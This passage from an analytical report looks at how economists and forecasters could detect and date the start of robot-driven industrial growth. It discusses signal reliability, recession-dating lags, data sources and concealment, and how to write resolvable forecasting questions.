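| Three independent alarms | 94% |
| One alarm, while a second independent signal stays quiet | 2% |

The second signal adds much less if the same boom can set off both. Suppose that when the first alarm is false, the second also goes off half the time. A second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and the probability rises from 16% to 25% instead of 62%. Orders for machine tools and reducers probably have this problem, because any investment boom raises both. Human hours per machine are a better second signal, since a boom that depends on hiring does not cut them by much.

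People who start with different probabilities can also disagree after seeing the same alarm. An analyst who began at 10% would reach 50% after one alarm, while one who began at 0.5% would reach only 4%. Cotra and Lee, who disagreed widely about when AI could become self-sufficient, would probably need several good signals before they agreed that growth had begun.

Governments can act before that agreement. If preparing unnecessarily costs a tenth as much as failing to prepare for real growth, preparation is worthwhile whenever the probability of real growth exceeds 10%, as it does after the first alarm in the example. Inspecting the factories involved would cost far less than building a power station, so it could make sense at a much lower probability.

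### How long economists take to date recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, decides when US recessions begin and end. Its dating committee studies six monthly series, including employment and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists how many months passed between each turning point and its announcement. The US has had six peaks, when recessions began, and six troughs, when growth resumed, since 1980.

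| Turning point | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| Trough | 8 months | 15 months | 21 months |

A trough is the closer comparison because the committee has to decide whether an improvement will last. An automated chain that doubled its output every year would grow 2.4-fold in 15 months and 3.4-fold in 21.

Even 21 months is probably too short to date the start of robot-driven growth. The committee has seen many recessions and has monthly data designed for dating them, but nobody has seen robot-driven growth begin. Different economic series also turn at different times. The committee dated the end of one recession to June 2009, although employment kept falling for another eight months.

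The wait makes the dates reliable. The committee has not changed any date it has announced since 1978. Its fastest decision came in 2020, when it took four months to announce that a recession had begun. It normally considers a decline's depth, breadth and duration, but the 2020 decline was so deep and widespread that the committee did not require it to last long.

The same reasoning could apply to onset. If an automated chain with very few workers doubled its output across mining, metals and machinery in a year, a committee could reasonably issue a provisional warning without waiting three years, then set the formal date once the chain had met the full definition. If output grew by only 30%, waiting the extra two years would be much more useful.

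### Faster sources

The choice of database can add months to the delay. In October 2026, Our World in Data's *New industrial robots installed per year* still ended in 2024, and its next update was due in April 2027. The IFR had already published its total for 2025 in September 2026.

Other sources could be faster than yearly robot counts, but each covers only part of an automated chain.

- **Company reports:** Listed companies publish revenue and investment every quarter or half-year, and often report how many people they employ. Output growing several times faster than employment would be worth investigating. Private and state-owned companies may publish much less, and companies that want investors have a reason to exaggerate automation.
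- **Satellite images:** Images can show new factories, power lines and mines while they are still under construction. They cannot show how many people work inside, although a large plant with little parking and no bus traffic would be suspicious.
- **Customs data:** Many countries publish monthly trade figures. If one country stops reporting its machinery imports, its trading partners' export figures can fill part of the gap. Machines that a country makes for itself do not appear.
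- **Electricity data:** Grid operators measure demand continuously, so they could notice a new industrial cluster long before yearly statistics did. They often keep individual customers' use confidential.

Publishing robot counts monthly instead of yearly could remove most of the nine-month wait, but it would speed up recognition by less than that suggests, because twelve high monthly readings during one boom are not twelve independent pieces of evidence. The observer would still have to find out whether the boom was ordinary.

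Inspectors could shorten that wait by examining how the machines are made. They could count the workers in a factory, ask who repairs its equipment, and visit its main suppliers. Within months, they could check whether the supply chain uses only a twentieth of the human work that production needs today. This audit could not show whether growth would continue, so it would support a provisional warning but not a formal date.

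### What could hide the start?

Confidentiality rules can hide a small beginning in one country, just as they can obscure growth in a customer industry with few suppliers. IFR's *World Robotics Industrial Robot Installations Database* (2024) notes that these rules usually hide figures for countries and applications with few or no reported installations.

Growth in a small special economic zone could also go unnoticed in national totals. If a zone produced 0.01% of a country's industrial output and doubled its output every year while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would take almost seven years to reach 1%. Separate figures for the zone would show the growth in the first year, so a government could hide it just by combining those figures with a larger region's.

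Suppliers might notice the zone sooner. Suppose it produces $1 billion of goods a year and spends $300 million on outside parts and machines. After five annual doublings it produces $32 billion, but it now makes more of its own inputs, and its outside purchases equal only 5% of output. Those purchases are still $1.6 billion, more than five times the original amount, so they have grown by about 40% a year. This growth would understate the growth in output, but suppliers would still notice it easily unless the zone spread its orders over many of them or bought through other companies.

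Military production would be harder to monitor, because governments often keep weapons output and plant locations secret. An automated arms industry might also look like ordinary rearmament, which can raise factory output very quickly with human workers. Outsiders could see more steel, electricity and machinery going into the sector without learning how much human work it used, so they could miss a real start or mistake ordinary rearmament for one.

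The chain becomes harder to conceal as it grows, since mines, smelters and power stations are difficult to hide. But if output doubles every year, two years of secrecy would let the chain grow fourfold before other governments began to respond.

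## How can the milestones be written as forecasting questions?

Forecasters can estimate the chance of robot-driven growth years before it appears in any statistics, but their estimates are only useful if people can later agree on who was right. A question *resolves* when someone decides its answer by rules written in advance. "Will robots transform industry by 2035?" might never resolve, because people could keep disagreeing about what counts as a transformation.

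### What makes a question resolvable

A good question includes a source, a threshold, a deadline, a rule for revised figures and a fallback in case the source stops publishing. Past robot statistics show that a missing detail can easily change the answer.

Rounding alone can change how a question resolves. The IFR reported that the stock of robots grew by 9% in 2025, but the totals to the nearest thousand give 8.9%. A question with a threshold of 9% would resolve Yes on the reported percentage and No on the totals. The IFR also sells its full yearly report and releases only selected figures for free, so a question should rely on a number anyone can check for free.

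Revisions to the data cause similar trouble. The IFR reported that robot installations fell by 12% in 2019 but later revised the fall to 8%, so whether they fell by more than 10% depends on which edition is used. Using the first published figure settles a question quickly, but the answer is sometimes wrong.

Changes in method can cause larger errors. Anyone extrapolating China's robot density from 470 in 2023 would have expected more than 500 in 2024, but the IFR's new count of workers cut the figure to 166. Comparing two years from the same edition avoids most such problems.

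A question also needs a deadline for the event and a later one for determining the answer. *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally…* (2024), a question on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, covers sales of household humanoids before 2031. But it is due to resolve on 31 December 2029, a year before that period ends.

If the source disappears, the organisers can turn to a second source or a panel of experts. They should choose the panel before anyone makes a forecast, so that nobody can later pick judges who favour one answer. If these backups fail too, they can annul the question, cancelling it without scoring anyone.

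### The Epoch AI and Metaculus series

In April 2026, Epoch AI and Metaculus released a series of questions on the future of robotics. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* lists ten robotics questions alongside the announcement. The table gives the community forecasts as of 15 October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | What it would reveal about onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can robots on sale build IKEA furniture on their own? | 21 November 2029 | 32 | Dexterity, but not reliable factory work |
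| When can robots on sale build a personal computer on their own? | 12 February 2030 | 23 | Skill at fine assembly |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 | Ability to do construction work |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 | A coming investment boom, automated or not |
| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 | Where a scarce part comes from |
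| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 5.26 | 15 | Investors' expectations |
| What is the most drone deliveries in any year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 | Almost nothing |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in a year before 2031? | 25% | 40 | Wartime demand |
| Will any armed forces deploy 5,000 quadrupeds in a conflict zone before 2031? | 40% | 62 | Wartime demand |
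| Will robots spread widely in US homes before 2033? | 3.71 criteria met | 18 | Household demand |

None of the ten covers how much human work goes into making a robot, or whether robots make more robots. Epoch AI's accompanying report also mostly leaves out robots making robots, and assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion.

The house question is the most relevant, because construction is the largest share of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. A robot that could build a small house could probably do much of the work on a factory site, although it would also have to be fast and cheap.

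Wartime factories could make a million ground vehicles with human workers, so reaching that number would not by itself show that robots are driving industrial growth. The factors listed with the forecast include Ukraine alone expecting to deploy 30,000 in 2026. Going from 30,000 to a million in 2030 would take 2.4-fold growth every year.

These forecasts may change a lot as more people join, because few have answered the questions so far. On 13 June 2026, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer…* had 19 forecasters and a median date in August 2030, six months later than the median in October.

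### Other live questions

The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. On 21 July 2026, 112 forecasters gave it a 74% chance, up from 45% in October 2025. A Yes would be weak evidence of onset, because price is not the main constraint on humanoids today.

On 22 October 2025, the median of 23 forecasts on the Metaculus question about household humanoids was 3.47 million sales. That is hard to reconcile with Bank of America's forecasts of 90,000 humanoids shipped for all uses in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which Fortune (2026) reported in March. If shipments grew by the same percentage each year between those dates, makers would ship about 2.4 million from 2026 to 2030. Even if households bought every one, sales would fall about a million short of the Metaculus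 median.

Forecasts on different sites also disagree. On Manifold, people bet mostly play money, and the market price serves as a probability. On 16 December 2025, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?* stood at 49%. In October 2025, a similar Metaculus question had a median of August 2032, with a quarter of the probability before late April 2029, which implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030. The gap could come from the wording, the forecasters or the incentives.

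Questions about labour are rare. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers…* compares future US employment in these jobs with 2025. It is more relevant to onset than questions about prices or sales, but a recession could also reduce employment, and an early robot boom might increase it.

Expert surveys could also help, such as LEAP, a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters about the future of AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that recent rounds covered robotics. A LEAP question on human hours per robot could show whether economists and AI scientists make different forecasts.

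### How questions go wrong

*Humanoid* is hard to define. Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2029?*, which stood at 60% in September 2024, counts only robots that meet requirements for height, weight, hands and running time and can lift a 5 kg box. Without those requirements, the total could pass 100,000 by the end of 2026 if Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and Bank of America's forecast for 2026 are both right. But a commenter on Manifold's *Will 1M humanoid robots be manufactured before 2033?* notes that Unitree's cheap G1 model comes without hands. Resolving such a question may therefore require sales figures for each version of each robot.

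Even a precisely defined sales threshold doesn't measure what buyers do with the robots. Fortune (2026) reported in June that many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies for places such as power plants and data centres, or for entertainment. A government could push sales past the threshold by ordering robots that do little useful work.

Forecasters sometimes treat company plans as evidence that the plans will succeed. Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end of 2027?* resolves Yes if credible reports indicate that Tesla has made at least 1,000 identical humanoids before 2028. The robots must use AI to walk, pick up objects and carry them without direct human control. In July 2024, one forecaster put the probability at 99.9%, citing Elon Musk's aim to have at least 1,000 robots working in Tesla's factory in 2025. The community forecast was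 only 10% in June 2025.

Commenters there also asked whether 1,000 robots amount to mass production, and whether people had secretly controlled some of the prototypes Tesla showed in public. A trader on Manifold's *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* bought Yes and cited the robot maker Figure's plan to deploy 100,000 robots by 2028. A question should count only robots that makers have built or delivered, not plans, orders or announced capacity.

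A single demonstration is also a weak standard. Manifold's *Will we see autonomous humanoid farmer robots by the end of 2025?* required a robot to match a video of a humanoid planting rice and to do a full day's work without human help. The second requirement is much harder to meet. The market resolved No, but if a robot had matched only the video, traders would have argued over how to resolve it.

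Small differences in wording also matter. The title of Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* sets a deadline at the end of 2029, but the rules refer to what robots can do in December 2030. The Metaculus question requires a robot that costs less than $20,000, and The Robot Report gives exactly that price for NEO, a household humanoid that its maker, 1X, claims can learn from video. Metaculus lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that make a Yes more likely on its question.

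Questions about repeated use would be better. State of AI, which got a prediction about humanoid funding wrong, now tracks whether customers renew their contracts, how much they use the robots, and how often people have to intervene. These figures would be more informative than sales, but companies would have to disclose them.

### A question about the rate of growth

Each of the next three questions tests one part of the change, not the whole definition of onset, which requires both very little human work and three years of fast growth.

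*Will the world's stock of industrial robots grow by at least 20% in two consecutive years by the end of 2031?* This resolves Yes if the IFR's operational stock grows by at least 20.0% in each of two consecutive years from 2026 to 2031. The organisers calculate each year's growth from the stock at the end of that year and the stock one year earlier, using the first IFR edition that gives both. If the IFR publishes only a rounded percentage, 20% is enough. Later revisions do not change the answer. If the IFR changes its definition of a robot or its assumed service life, the organisers use its figures on the old basis or, if it gives none, the sum of the latest 12 years of installations on the old definition. If the IFR has not published figures for 2031 by 31 December 2032, a panel of three statisticians, whom the organisers name when the question opens, estimates any missing figures by 30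 June 2033. If the panel cannot agree, the organisers annul the question.

From 2018 to 2025, growth stayed between about 9% and 15%. If installations in 2026 match the IFR's forecast, the question would resolve Yes by the end of 2028 only with about 1.4 million installations in 2027 and 1.6 million in 2028. The IFR's forecasts imply only about 700,000 in 2027.

The rule on service life prevents the question from falsely resolving Yes. If the IFR decided that robots last 15 years instead of 12, about 500,000 old robots would return to the count, and the stock would rise by roughly 10% even if no new robots were installed. Moving humanoids into the industrial category could have a similar effect.

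A Yes would show that factories were adding robots much faster than in recent years, but not who or what built the robots. Even the slowest of the demand surges based on Epoch AI's wartime cases, with installations growing by 55% a year, would produce a Yes in its third year. A No would not rule out onset, because the automated chain might still be small or might rely on machines that the IFR does not count.

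### A question about the mechanism

> *Will robot production rise at least 2.2-fold within three years without an increase in the human work behind it?* This resolves Yes if, in any year up to 2033, worldwide robot production is at least 2.2 times its level three years earlier and the total human hours that go into it are no higher than they were then. The source is a yearly survey by a research institute that the organisers name when the question opens. The survey weights each robot by how much work it can do compared with a fixed reference model. Hours include work by suppliers in every country, contractors, installers and the people who make replacement machinery. The organisers compare the central estimates for both years from the same edition of the survey. They annul the question if, by the end of 2034, the institute has not published comparable figures for two years at least three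 years apart.

The 2.2-fold rise matches the growth in the definition of onset. For it to happen without an increase in total hours, hours per robot would have to fall by about 55%. Using total hours helps exclude an ordinary boom, in which total hours rise even though workers improve with practice.

The hardest edge case is a simpler robot design, which could make the question resolve Yes without any automation. A small fall in total hours could also be sampling error.

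A Yes answer would be good evidence that the number of workers no longer limited robot production. It would not show that mines, power stations and builders could expand in the same way, or that the robots had replaced the workers.

Nobody runs such a survey yet, so the question could not open until someone paid for one. A question on the network-adjusted capital share (the part of a good's price that goes to owners of capital once every supplier is counted) could open sooner. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figure for electronics will pass 80% by 2032. But higher prices alone could make the question resolve Yes, and the resolution rules would have to cover changes in the lab's method.

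### A question about composition

> *Will American machinery output outgrow GDP by at least 30% over three years by the end of 2032?* This resolves Yes if, in any year from 2027 to 2032, the ratio of machinery output to real GDP is at least 30% higher than three years earlier and machinery output is at least 20% above its highest yearly level from 2016 to 2026. Machinery output is the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production for machinery, averaged over each year, and real GDP is the Bureau of Economic Analysis's figure. The organisers use the figures available on 31 December of the year after the one being tested, and take both years of each series from the same release. If the Federal Reserve stops publishing the index, they use the Bureau's measure of real gross output in machinery. If neither is available, they annul the question.

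In the earlier example of a small automated chain, the question would resolve Yes on the data for year five, even though total output grows by only 4.4% that year. The condition about past levels helps exclude growth that is only a recovery from a slump.

A boom in data centres could still produce a Yes, since the American machinery category includes turbines, cooling equipment and machines for making chips. The index could also miss automated production, because the Federal Reserve estimates output in some industries partly from the hours people work. Waiting until the end of the following year gives the Federal Reserve time to correct such errors.

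Binder's models predict that the economy will turn towards equipment that can produce more goods in the early stage. A Yes would show that this was happening, but not how much human work the machinery required. The chain might also begin abroad, so organisers should ask the same question about China, Japan and Germany.

### Conditional and linked questions

A *conditional question* counts only if some other event happens. An example is "If the machinery question resolves Yes, will the question about human work also resolve Yes?" The organisers annul this question if machinery output does not surge.

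Conditional forecasts can reveal why people disagree. Let A be a Yes on machinery and B a Yes on human work. Then

P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A)

Suppose two forecasters both give A, the machinery surge, a 20% chance, and both give B a 1% chance if A doesn't happen. One expects a surge to be an ordinary boom and gives B a 15% chance if A happens, while the other gives it 60%. Their overall forecasts for B are 3.8% and 12.8%. They agree on how likely a surge is, so they should discuss how to interpret one.

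Cotra and Lee have a similar disagreement about robot bodies. Cotra considers a world where AI is good enough to operate today's bodies, so the main question is how many bodies there are. Lee doubts that today's bodies are good enough. A conditional question could separate the quality of the AI from the quality of the bodies: if AI can control robots as well as remote human operators by 2030, will robots on sale that year be able to build a computer? A low probability would mean forecasters see the bodies as an obstacle too.

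A linked set of questions can also test the order of events. Machinery output could rise first, followed by the number of robots, in both an ordinary boom and the onset of robot-driven growth, so the set also needs a question about human working hours. Forecasters could give a probability for each order and update these as questions resolve.

A question about the order of two milestones should ask directly which will happen first, because separate median dates are a poor guide. Metaculus forecasters expect robots to build IKEA furniture less than three months before they can build a computer, but both dates are very uncertain, so the chance that furniture comes first may be only slightly above half. The resolution rules should date each event by the period the data cover, not by when the data are published. Otherwise machinery output could seem to rise before robot installations only because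 the IFR publishes its figures later.
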